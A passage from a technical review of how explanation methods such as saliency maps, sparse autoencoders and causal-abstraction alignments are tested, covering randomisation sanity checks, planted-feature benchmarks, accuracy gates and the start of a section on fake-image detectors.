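The second test uses networks trained on random labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained networks on them until training accuracy exceeded 95%. A large network can reach this accuracy by memorising each image, but on test images these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels, using the same test images.

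Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated gradients again changed mainly in sign, and the shape of the digit remained intact. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst could mistake such a map for one from a properly trained network.

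High training accuracy does not rule out the problem. These networks had fitted their training set almost perfectly but classified new images no better than chance, and some of their maps still looked reasonable.

### Signs and display

One objection to these results is about how researchers draw the maps. Software often plots absolute values, which discards the sign of each attribution, and the sign is what changed in integrated gradients. On this view, the method responds to the weights as it should, but the plots don't show it.

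A simple image of 1,000 pixels, with 200 of ink and 800 of background with the value zero, shows how much the choice matters. Like gradient × input, integrated gradients with a black baseline multiply each score by the pixel's value, so every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. Suppose two networks are so different that their scores on the ink are statistically independent, with positive and negative scores equally likely.

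| Comparison of the two maps | Expected rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0.98 |
| Signed values | 0 |

With absolute values, both maps rank the same 200 ink pixels above the same 800 background pixels, so their disagreement within the ink hardly affects the correlation. When the signs are kept, the background falls in the middle of the ranking, and the maps disagree at random about which ink pixels rank above it and which below. The correlation of 0.98 therefore results from multiplying by the image and is not evidence about the networks.

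The objection is right about the method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with integrated gradients on an Inception network. It also found that the rank correlation dropped to nearly zero once the last layer was random, and stayed there. It compared eight methods, and all those that backpropagate gradients without modifying them were sensitive to the weights.

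This is less reassuring for someone who has to read the map. Both maps in the example outline the digit, and a reader who sees red and blue speckles inside the outline cannot tell which pattern comes from the trained network. Signed colours let a reader see a difference between two maps side by side, but a user of a detector normally has only one map.

Rank correlations and rescaled heat maps also do not reflect the overall size of the scores. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled all their maps and argued that viewers could not see the total of the integrated gradients in a picture anyway. But printing the total next to the map would be informative here, because the scores must sum to almost zero if a random network's output hardly differs between the photograph and a black image.

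### Why random filters outline objects

A map of a random network can outline an object even when the method does not multiply by the image. Adebayo and colleagues traced this to convolution, the basic operation of most image classifiers, which slides a small filter across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. They analysed a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The same outlining occurs in one dimension.

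In a small example, the input is a row of eight pixels, bright on the left and dark on the right, and the filter has the arbitrary weights 0.6, 0.3 and −1.1. At each position, the filter multiplies the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour by these weights and adds the products. A ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, and the network's output is the sum of the resulting values.

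| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter output after the ReLU | – | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Gradient of the network's output | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0 | 0 |

In the flat areas the weighted sum is negative, so the ReLU's output and gradient are both zero. The filter is active only where bright meets dark, and the gradient map marks the four pixels around that edge. Other weights might give flat areas a constant non-zero gradient, but the map would still change only near edges, because the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter positions are active.

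In a photograph of a bird against the sky, nearly all the edges belong to the bird, so an untrained filter with random weights will produce a map that highlights the bird. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that something similar may happen when many layers of such filters are stacked, but they did not prove it. They did show that the output of an edge detector, which involves no classifier, looks strikingly like a guided backpropagation map.

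A common argument for attribution maps is that they must be informative because they highlight the right object. The obvious baseline for this claim is an untrained network with the same architecture. If its maps overlap the object nearly as often, the overlap is due to the convolutions and to the object being centred and in focus in the photograph.

A map of an untrained network can still be faithful to that network. The network in the table responds to the edge, and changing any of the four marked pixels would change its output. Its map is therefore faithful, although it provides no evidence about the class.

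### Confounding by the task

That last point is also a problem for the test itself. The digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a correct method should then give them similar maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made this argument in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and called the problem confounding. The task determines both what the trained model learns and what the test images look like, so a comparison on one task mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the images.

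Their proposal is to average over several tasks. If S(x; M) is the map of image x for model M, M_t is a model trained on task t, and M′ is a random model, the effect of training on the map is

Λ(x) = Σ_t ( S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′) ) · Pr(t | x).

One experiment used two tasks: ordinary digit recognition and an invented task in which a network learned to detect damaged digits. In the invented task, half the images had the bottom half of the digit erased. If both tasks are equally likely at the outset, an intact digit comes from the ordinary task with probability 2/3 and from the invented one with probability 1/3, because only half the invented task's images are intact. For guided backpropagation, the difference between the trained and random maps is close to zero on the ordinary task, as Adebayo and colleagues had found. It is clearly not zero on the invented task, so the average over the two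 tasks, weighted by these probabilities, is not zero either.

Yona and Greenfeld also built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST digits and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition. Both reached 99% test accuracy. They then paired small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the picture from one group of five categories. A ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the relevant object, while the maps of an untrained ResNet18 had positive scores in both pictures.

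This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The evidence is only a few example maps without similarity scores, but one clear case of dependence is enough to disprove the claim. The method is still not trustworthy on ordinary photographs of single objects, where it gave nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one. Many images that people submit to deepfake detectors are similar, with one face in the middle of the frame, so readers can't tell from a highlighted face whether the detector has learned anything about faces.

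Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with an explanation method whose output does not depend on that model. But they conclude that, when done carefully, the test is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, because both methods they compared passed.

### The order of randomisation

Another problem is that the randomization starts at the output layer. After the first step, only the last layer is random and the trained feature detectors below it still work, so a faithful map could remain much the same.

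Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has two channels over four cells, with activations (0, 6, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 3, 1), and the score for "bird" is a weighted sum of the channels. With trained weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the Grad-CAM map is (0, 3.8, 1.6, 0.2). Replacing the weights with random values of 0.1 and 0.4 gives (0, 2.2, 1.4, 0.4). Both maps rank the cells in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, yet both correctly describe how much each cell contributes to the score. The second cell has the largest value in both because both channels are most active there.

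Similar maps in the early steps are therefore only weak evidence against a method. A fairer test would first establish, perhaps by deleting pixels, that the two models respond to different parts of the image. Guided backpropagation still fails despite this objection, because its maps barely changed when every layer was random, or when Adebayo and colleagues overwrote any single layer.

Dissimilar maps are also weak evidence in a method's favour. A method that ignored the image and printed random noise, using the network's weights to seed the random number generator, would get a perfect result, because any change to the weights would produce entirely new noise. Some researchers nevertheless treat a pass as positive evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image classifier called HiT, interprets low correlations between HiT's maps before and after randomisation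 as suggesting that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test only supports the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights in some way.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Researchers have also applied this kind of test to methods that interpret language models by describing their internal activations. These are not attribution methods, because they don't score the parts of the input, but the question is still whether they need a competent model to produce plausible results.

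A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce the activations of one layer of a language model. Its hidden layer is many times wider than the activations and is constrained so that only a few of its units, called latents, are active at once. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one concept. Because there are tens of thousands of latents, they have another language model write a description of each from the texts that activate it most. An automatic interpretability score then measures how well a model given the description can identify where the latent is active.

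Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model: the models before training, models with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and models of this second kind that kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token, or piece of a word, at the input). As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred. They scored 100 latents for each autoencoder.

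In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the control was near chance. On other quality measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the activations, the random models also tended to be closer to the trained one than to the control. The gap in interpretability scores between trained and random versions was larger in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers, and in which autoencoders found more structure in models trained on chess games than in random ones. Whether these methods can distinguish trained from random models therefore depends on the size of the model and the kind of data.

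In a random model, a typical latent was active on one word, such as "small" or "tasks", wherever it occurred. Such a latent is very easy to describe and gets a high score. In the trained model, some latents were active on many words with a common theme, such as economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is zero if all the activity is on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained model, this entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

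A likely reason for the high scores is that random layers preserve structure already in the text. Suppose each input vector is x = Dz plus noise, where z is a list of features, mostly near zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z plus transformed noise. This changes the features' directions but leaves z itself unchanged, and so just as sparse. An autoencoder can still find the features, and since each word has its own embedding, many of them will be words. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks may also make data look sparser than it was, but they did not determine which effect explains the results on Pythia.

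The descriptions of these latents can be correct, since a random transformer does contain a direction that responds to "small". But a high score does not show that the model has learned to compute something.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and kept the language model intact. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, this version scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. With another type of autoencoder, the constrained version explained 79% of the variance in the activations, and the ordinary one explained 85%.

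The constraint is looser than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in other directions set by training (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the explained variance fell to 58%. When they froze the part that determines which texts activate a latent, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Training clearly contributes something, but a good score does not show how much.

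Their experiment with artificial data is more damaging, because the true features were known. They generated activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

### Causal abstraction on models that cannot do the task

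Causal abstraction is used to claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, which is a stronger claim than a list of latents supports. The evidence comes from interchange interventions. These run a model on one input while setting a chosen variable to the value it would have had on another input, as described in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods.

The sentence "Ann and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to" should continue with "Ann". One possible algorithm first checks whether the names follow the order ABBA, as here, or ABAB, and then outputs A or B accordingly. A second sentence, "Cat and Dan found a key, and Cat gave it to", has the order ABAB. If we copy the value "ABAB" from the second run into the first, the algorithm outputs "Ben". Researchers then copy the corresponding part of the network's hidden state in the same way and check whether the network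 also outputs "Ben". The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Finding the corresponding part requires an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses the hidden state so that one block of numbers represents the algorithm's variable. Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions and train it to make the network and the algorithm agree. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without this restriction, using reversible neural networks of up to eight layers as alignment maps for this task.

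| Model | Can it do the name task? | Agreement with the algorithm, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes tested, random weights | No | 100% |
| Pythia 31M and 70M, fully trained | No | Lower than with random weights |
| Pythia 410M, throughout training | From about step 3,000 | Nearly perfect with an eight-layer map |

A second task asks whether two pairs of vectors have the same relation, equal or unequal. The most complex map reached over 80% on this task for a small network with random weights.

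In these cases, the ability to do the task comes from the alignment map, which is trained on examples that include the correct answers. A random transformer keeps almost all the information about its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can extract the names and their order from the hidden state and then change that state to produce the desired answer. Attribution methods are not fitted to correct answers, so they cannot fail in this particular way.

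Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for its task. Two of these conditions are that no two inputs lead to the same hidden state and that the network solves the task. Untrained models don't solve the task, so the proof doesn't cover them and the evidence about them comes only from the experiments.

Researchers have a much better chance of noticing that a model cannot do the task if they use a restricted alignment map, such as a linear one, and test it on names absent from its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested the alignment map on such names, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had learned facts about particular names. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement with the algorithm only in the fully trained 410M model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the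 model's own. However, Sutter and colleagues caution that they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps, and that even these sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the model got the answer right.

### Trained models with little skill

Unlike a network with random weights, a weak detector has usually learned some cues. PE-518, for example, missed most of the fakes in circulation but did very well on the standard benchmarks, and its weights contain cues that work on those benchmarks. A faithful map for a circulating image might show that the detector failed to detect those cues or detected them in the wrong place.

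The networks trained on shuffled labels are closer to a detector like PE-518, since they too did well on their training data and failed on new images. But they had memorised individual pictures, whereas the detector has presumably learned something that many benchmark fakes have in common, so the two could produce quite different maps.

The few results on trained models that lack the relevant skill differ. Yona and Greenfeld included a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet but not on the paired pictures. Its maps had positive scores in both pictures, like those of the untrained network. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, by contrast, the two small Pythia models were harder to align with the algorithm after training than before, although they could not do the task either time. They suspect that late in training these models squeeze their hidden states into a few directions, which makes the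 information harder to reach.

These experiments show that several popular explanation methods can give plausible results for a model with no skill, so a plausible explanation is not a reason to believe that a model has skill. None of the experiments varied how strongly a model favours one class. Measuring how much an explanation deteriorates as a trained model gets worse requires images in which researchers have planted the evidence.

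## Benchmarks with known answers and the accuracy requirement

Researchers plant evidence by building a dataset, or altering an existing one, so that they know which features determine the label. They then train a classifier on it and score each attribution map by how well it picks out those features. Unlike a deletion test, this method doesn't require damaging the test images.

### Two ways to plant evidence

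One way is to draw the images from scratch. Osman, Arras and Samek (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, rendered scenes of three to ten solid shapes on a grey surface and generated questions about them, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Each answer depends on a single object, and the rendering software supplies a mask of that object's pixels. After reducing a map to one positive score per pixel, they calculate

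mass accuracy = (total score inside the mask) / (total score in the image)

rank accuracy = (number of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask) / K,

where K is the number of pixels in the mask. The average mask covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, so a map with the same score everywhere would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03.

The other way is to alter real photographs. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* why adding a feature to the photographs is not enough. Suppose every X-ray from a cancer centre has a watermark in the corner. A model could be accurate either by using the watermark or by ignoring it and detecting tumours, so nobody could say what a correct map should highlight.

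Zhou and colleagues therefore change the labels first. They keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, and then add the watermark only to images whose new label is positive. A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r).

With r = 0.5 the new labels are coin tosses, so p* is 50% and any skill must come from the watermark. A model could still beat p* by luck on a finite test set. For N test images, the probability of reaching accuracy p by luck is at most the binomial probability of pN or more successes in N trials with success rate p*. The test sets had 200 photographs. At r = 0.5, a model that ignored the watermark would have less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of getting at least 95% right. At r = 0.9 the chance would be about 0.8%.

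A map's score is the share of its total attribution that falls in the area where the watermark could appear. The area is the same for images without a watermark, because a model can also base its answer on the watermark's absence.

### What a low score can mean

A low score may mean either that the explanation method missed the features the model used, or that it found them correctly but the model used the wrong ones. The mask shows which pixels a model should use, and a model that hasn't learned the task may use others.

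Osman and colleagues give three examples of this from CLEVR-XAI, a larger version of their benchmark. They chose the colour questions that the model answered wrongly with the highest confidence. The table gives the mass accuracy of four of the eleven methods they tested. One of the four, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output backwards through the network and divides each unit's share among the units that feed it.

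| Object in question | True colour | Model's answer | LRP | Integrated gradients | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber ball | Yellow | Brown | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small shiny object | Red | Brown | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Small shiny block | Purple | Blue | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

In the first case, all eleven methods scored zero, but the scene contained a small brown cylinder that would explain the answer, so it is reasonable to attribute the scores to the model. In the second, Osman and colleagues conclude that the model found the right object but misread its colour, which fits the LRP map but not the gradient map. In the third, they think the model looked at a large blue cube, but the gradient map puts 94% of its score on the purple block. Without independent knowledge of what the model did, nobody can tell which of these maps is faithful.

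A high score can be undeserved for the same reason. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes people crediting a method because its map highlights the object they expect, although the network was using something else. The same problem affects benchmarks for graph networks, which classify structures made of nodes and links, such as molecules. Some of these benchmarks attach a known motif to each graph as the correct explanation, but *BAGEL* (2022) points out that it isn't always clear whether the model used the motif. A poorly trained network may never have learned it.

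Permutation importance is ambiguous in the same way. It falls as a model loses skill, so a feature that scores low in a weak model could be one that a better model would rely on heavily.

Some measures become unstable when the model is weak. *MIB* tests methods that search a language model for a circuit, a subset of its components that carries out a task. It defines the circuit's faithfulness as

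f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the gap in logits between the correct answer and the answer that would be correct for an altered version of the input. The formula uses the values of m for the circuit C, the full network N, and the network with every component disabled, ∅. If m(∅) is 0 and m(N) is 4, a circuit with m(C) = 3.6 has a faithfulness of 0.9. If the model can hardly do the task and m(N) is only 0.1, a circuit with m(C) = 0.3 scores 3, and one with m(C) = −0.1 scores −1. These last two circuits behave almost identically, but dividing by a number close to zero magnifies the difference between them.

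### Accuracy gates

Researchers address these problems with an accuracy gate, a rule that includes a model or example in the study only if predictions are correct often enough. Gates can apply to whole models, to classes or kinds of question, or to single examples.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, each with a watermark, blur or other planted change, and r = 0.5. They analysed only the 70% of networks with test accuracy above 95%. *MIB* requires that a model generally do the task well, including on the altered inputs. *GInX-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for graph explanations, uses two kinds of network partly because they score highly on its real-world datasets.

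Osman and colleagues applied all three kinds of accuracy requirement, to the network, the type of question and the individual example. Their network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, which they considered good enough for judging explanations. On more complex questions it averaged 93.3%, but its accuracy on some kinds of counting question was as low as 72.2%, so they left out all questions that involved counting. They also discarded every example the network got wrong, including in their deletion test, so that test's accuracy curve starts at 100%.

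| Level | Study | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Zhou and colleagues | Test accuracy above 95% |
| Model | *MIB* | Good performance on the task and on altered inputs |
| Model | *GInX-Eval* | Architectures that score highly on real-world data |
| Kind of question | Osman and colleagues | No questions that involve counting |
| Example | Osman and colleagues | Correct answers only |

A model may do well on one task and badly on another, so an accuracy requirement has to apply to each task separately. In *MIB*, GPT-2 Small completes 92% of sentences correctly in the task about who received an object, compared with 71% for the much larger Llama-3.1 8B. But GPT-2 Small answers only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about colours correctly and gets none of the additions right, so an analysis of how it adds numbers would have nothing to explain.

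### How many correct answers beat guessing

The weakest sensible accuracy requirement excludes models that may only be guessing. With 100 cases split evenly between two classes, a guesser gets 50 right on average. It gets 58 or more right with probability 6.7%, and 59 or more with probability 4.4%. A model therefore needs 59 correct answers to beat guessing at the 5% level in a one-sided test. With 20 cases it needs 15 (75%), and with 1,000 it needs 527 (52.7%).

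This test is easy to misuse. If researchers try 20 models that all guess independently, the probability that at least one reaches 59 is about 60%, so a study of many detectors needs a stricter threshold. Failing the test is only weak evidence that a model is guessing, because a model with a true accuracy of 55% would reach 59 only about a quarter of the time. If the classes are unbalanced, the model has to beat the accuracy of always predicting the more common class (e.g. "always fake"), not 50%.

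A model that passes may still have very little skill. This is more likely with larger test sets, where even a small margin over chance can be statistically significant. For example, 527 correct predictions out of 1,000 is a significant result, but a model with that accuracy is almost useless.

### Lucky guesses survive the filter

A weak model gets many of its correct answers by luck, so a study that keeps only the examples it classified correctly will still include many lucky guesses.

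Suppose a model has learned to classify a share k of cases correctly and guesses between two equally likely labels in the rest. Its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1. Lucky guesses make up 1 − a of all cases and (1 − a)/a of the correct answers.

The last column of the table shows how this affects a benchmark. Each value is the average mass accuracy over correct answers only, assuming that a map scores 0.1 when the model guesses and 0.8 otherwise.

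| Accuracy | Known, per 100 cases | Lucky guesses, per 100 cases | Lucky share of correct answers | Average mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 20 | 40 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 60 | 20 | 25% | 0.63 |
| 95% | 90 | 5 | 5% | 0.76 |

The same attribution method scores 0.76 on one model and 0.33 on another, although it works equally well on both and the models classified all the examples correctly. At 60% accuracy, filtering out misclassified examples removes the 40 wrong guesses in every 100 examples but keeps 40 lucky guesses, which are just as uninformative.

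Lucky guesses make up a smaller share of correct answers when there are more than two options. For K equally likely options and accuracy a, that share is (1 − a)/(a(K − 1)). Qwen-2.5 0.5B scores 58% on the harder science questions in *MIB*, which have four options, so about 24% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. With the same accuracy on a two-way task, the share would be 72%.

A real model's cases seldom divide so neatly into knowledge and guesses. A "guess" also has causes, such as a patch of background that happened to push the score toward the correct class, and a faithful map will highlight that patch. Filtering by confidence would help only if the model was less confident when it was guessing.

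For a model that favours one class, luck is concentrated in that class. Take the detector that labels 95% of fakes and 52% of genuine images correctly, and suppose that it knows the same share k of each class. When it doesn't know, it answers "fake" with probability q. Then

k + (1 − k)q = 0.95 and k + (1 − k)(1 − q) = 0.52.

Adding the two equations gives k = 0.47. Of every 95 fakes that the model labels correctly, 47 are known and 48 are lucky guesses, compared with only 5 lucky guesses in every 52 correctly labelled genuine images. If a study kept only correct answers and looked mainly at fakes, about half of its explanations would be of lucky guesses, even though the model's accuracy on fakes is 95%.

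### Pooled accuracy can hide a failed class

A benchmark might admit only models with a pooled accuracy of at least 80%. On a balanced two-class test set, this rule excludes any model that gets half of one class wrong, because such a model can reach at most 75%. On an unbalanced set, the rule can admit such a model. If 70% of the images are fake, a detector that is right on 95% of fakes and 50% of genuine images has a pooled accuracy of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 81.5%, and passes.

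With many classes, a model can fail completely on one and still have high overall accuracy, even if the set is balanced. For example, a model with ten equally common classes can get every example of one class wrong and still reach 80% by averaging 89% on the other nine.

The remedy is to set an accuracy requirement for each class and report the number of examples in each. If a class has only 20 images, the requirement is still weaker than it looks, because 15 correct answers are barely distinguishable from coin tosses.

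### Competent models with poor explanations

Because the accuracy requirement makes it nearly certain that a model relies on the planted features, a low score is evidence against the explanation method. No method that Zhou and colleagues tried consistently put close to 100% of its attribution in the right area. The best, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, put an average of 69% there when the area covered 40% of the image. A random map would have put 40% there. The maps also tended to show the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they were more misleading about negative predictions than positive ones.

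The same researchers tested attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a language model's summary of a text. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifier was over 97% accurate, which it could only achieve by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

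For r above 0.5, both the planted feature M and the rest of the photograph, O, carry information. Zhou and colleagues worked out how to divide the credit by treating M and O as two players, with the classifier's accuracy a(·) as the payoff. The Shapley value of M is

½[a(M) − a(∅) + a(M ∪ O) − a(O)].

They assume the planted feature alone gives the classifier its full accuracy p, so a(M) and a(M ∪ O) both equal p. With nothing visible, a(∅) is 0.5, and a(O) is at most r. M's share of the total credit is then at least (2p − r − 0.5)/(2p − 1). For r = 0.6, this minimum is 90% when p is 1 but only 75% when p is 0.7, so the known answer is less precise for weaker classifiers. Of the combinations they tested on near-perfect classifiers, only SHAP with the watermark gave the planted feature a clearly smaller share as r rose.

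They also tracked the maps during training as a network's accuracy rose. Attribution to the planted feature should have risen too. It did so most consistently for SHAP with a watermark, while the trend for the other methods and features was very mild or noisy. This is the closest these benchmarks come to testing whether a map shows how accurate a model is, and for the most part the maps did not show it.

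### Scores also depend on confidence and object size

Even among correct answers, scores depend on more than the attribution method. Osman and colleagues compared all correct answers to simple questions with two subsets. One contained answers to which the model assigned a probability above 0.99999, and the other contained answers about objects larger than 1,000 pixels.

| Mean mass accuracy | All correct answers | Very confident | Large object |
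|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

They conclude that the score reflects the model's confidence and the question's difficulty as well as the quality of the method. Confidence and difficulty may overlap, since a model is probably more confident about objects that are large and in full view. For most methods, the score rises only slightly with confidence, and a plain gradient's score rises far more with object size than with confidence.

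The ranking also contradicts the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues, in which plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Osman and colleagues suspect that changing a model's weights is too remote from the prediction task to be a good test. Another explanation is that these scenes contain several objects, since Yona and Greenfeld found that guided backpropagation does respond to the model in such images. Grad-CAM's resolution is also too low to outline the small objects, even if it located them perfectly. Its map for this network has 7 × 7 cells of about 330 pixels each, while the small objects average 189 pixels. A poor score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that Grad-CAM is unfaithful.

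### What a passed gate leaves open

High accuracy shows that a model has found a cue that works, but not which cue, unless the labels rule out the alternatives. Zhou and colleagues retested an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label and was assumed to be the correct explanation. A model trained on it was highly accurate when given either the background alone or the animal alone. They make a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which compares pairs of models trained to give certain features more or less importance. They argue that a model could rely on the background alone where an object in the foreground merely correlates with the background label.

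*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found a related problem with a common graph benchmark. The planted motif is shaped like a house, with a square base and a triangular roof. For several types of node, the square or the triangle alone was enough for a correct prediction in nearly all cases. An explanation that highlighted only the triangle would score lower for missing three of the motif's six links, even though the model could predict correctly without them.

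A **suppressor variable** has no statistical association with the class but helps a model remove noise from a feature that does, so it is unclear whether the known answer should include it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tests methods on two datasets designed around suppressors. XAI-TRIS contains 40,000 small images in which a Tetris-like shape on a noisy background determines the class, and the other dataset contains brain scans with artificial lesions. Under the paper's standard, a method that gives credit to suppressors makes false-positive attributions.

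In a simple example, the class z is +1 or −1, the first feature is x₁ = z + n, and the second is x₂ = n, where n is random noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The second feature alone contains no information about the class. The model x₁ − x₂ is always right because the noise cancels, while a model that uses only x₁ is right 69% of the time. For an input with z = 1 and n = 2, the features are x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, so x₁ − x₂ gives the correct class, 1.

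| Model | Accuracy | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Share of attribution on x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 100% | +3 | −2 | 60% |
| x₁ | 69% | +3 | 0 | 100% |

Here the perfect model gets the worse score, although its attributions describe it correctly. A benchmark that penalises those attributions is measuring whether a map is evidence about the input, which is a legitimate aim but is not the same as measuring faithfulness. An accuracy gate cannot resolve this conflict and would admit only the lower-scoring model.

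Competent models can also rely on features that mean nothing to people. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) defines overinterpretation as finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain no meaningful features. It can be detected by searching for a sufficient subset, a set of pixels that keeps the model confident of its prediction when all the others are hidden. If a few pixels of a ruler are enough for a confident diagnosis of cancer, test accuracy may not reveal the problem. Combining several models, or hiding random parts of the input during training, partly reduced overinterpretation.

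A confident, correct prediction passes every gate in the table above, so these cases would enter a benchmark as good examples. A faithful explanation of one would show scattered, meaningless pixels, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the explanation method had failed.

The size of the sufficient subset often indicated whether the classifier had labelled the image correctly, so an explanation can carry some statistical information about errors. But to use that information, someone would first have to measure how subset size relates to accuracy on labelled images from the same domain.

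### The case against gating

Studies that keep only correct predictions leave out the cases that people most want explained. If a detector flags a photographer's genuine picture as fake, the photographer has little interest in how well the method explains the detector's correct answers. An engineer looking for faults also mostly examines errors. Neither would learn from such a study whether the maps they rely on are faithful.

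Osman and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that wrong predictions add noise, because a good explanation method scores badly when the model relied on the wrong object. This is a sound reason to exclude errors when ranking methods, but it doesn't imply that scores would be the same on errors. They report no average for the 734 simple questions that their network got wrong.

Omitting those 734 maps makes little difference for this network. If every one of them had scored zero, LRP's mean mass accuracy would have dropped from 0.85 to 0.83. But for a detector that is wrong on a quarter of its inputs, the same filter would exclude a quarter of the explanations its users will see.

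Filtering by example also makes models hard to compare. A weak model may get mainly the easy images right, so its maps are tested on easier images than a strong model's. Restricting the comparison to images that both models classify correctly makes it fairer, but discards even more of the difficult images.

One way around this is to create errors deliberately as well. A network trained by Zhou and colleagues' method with r = 0.5 relies almost entirely on the watermark. If researchers add the watermark to test images with a negative label, the network should label nearly all of them positive. These errors would have a known cause, so a faithful map should highlight the watermark as strongly as it does for correct predictions. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar trial run on models guaranteed to rely on known features before analysing a real model.

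Benchmarks with planted errors test explanations only on confident mistakes that have a single cause and come from a model that learned its training task well. A detector that performs near chance on the images it is given uses cues that nobody planted, so testing its maps still requires deletion tests and control maps on real images.

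## Measurements on fake-image detectors and chest X-ray models

Ordinary photographs have no planted evidence to check explanation maps against, so researchers use other tests. They compare the maps for correct and incorrect predictions, remove the highlighted regions and measure how much the model's score changes, or check the maps against outlines of the object the model should have found.

### Maps of right and wrong verdicts

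*Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021) tested seven detectors on 1,869 face-swap videos collected from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili, and on about as many genuine videos. One detector, Multi-Task, labelled nearly everything "fake" and had an F1 score of 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "fake" labels that are right) and recall (the share of fakes caught). Labelling every video "fake" gives the same score on a balanced set. Xception, which did distinguish the classes to some extent, scored 66%.

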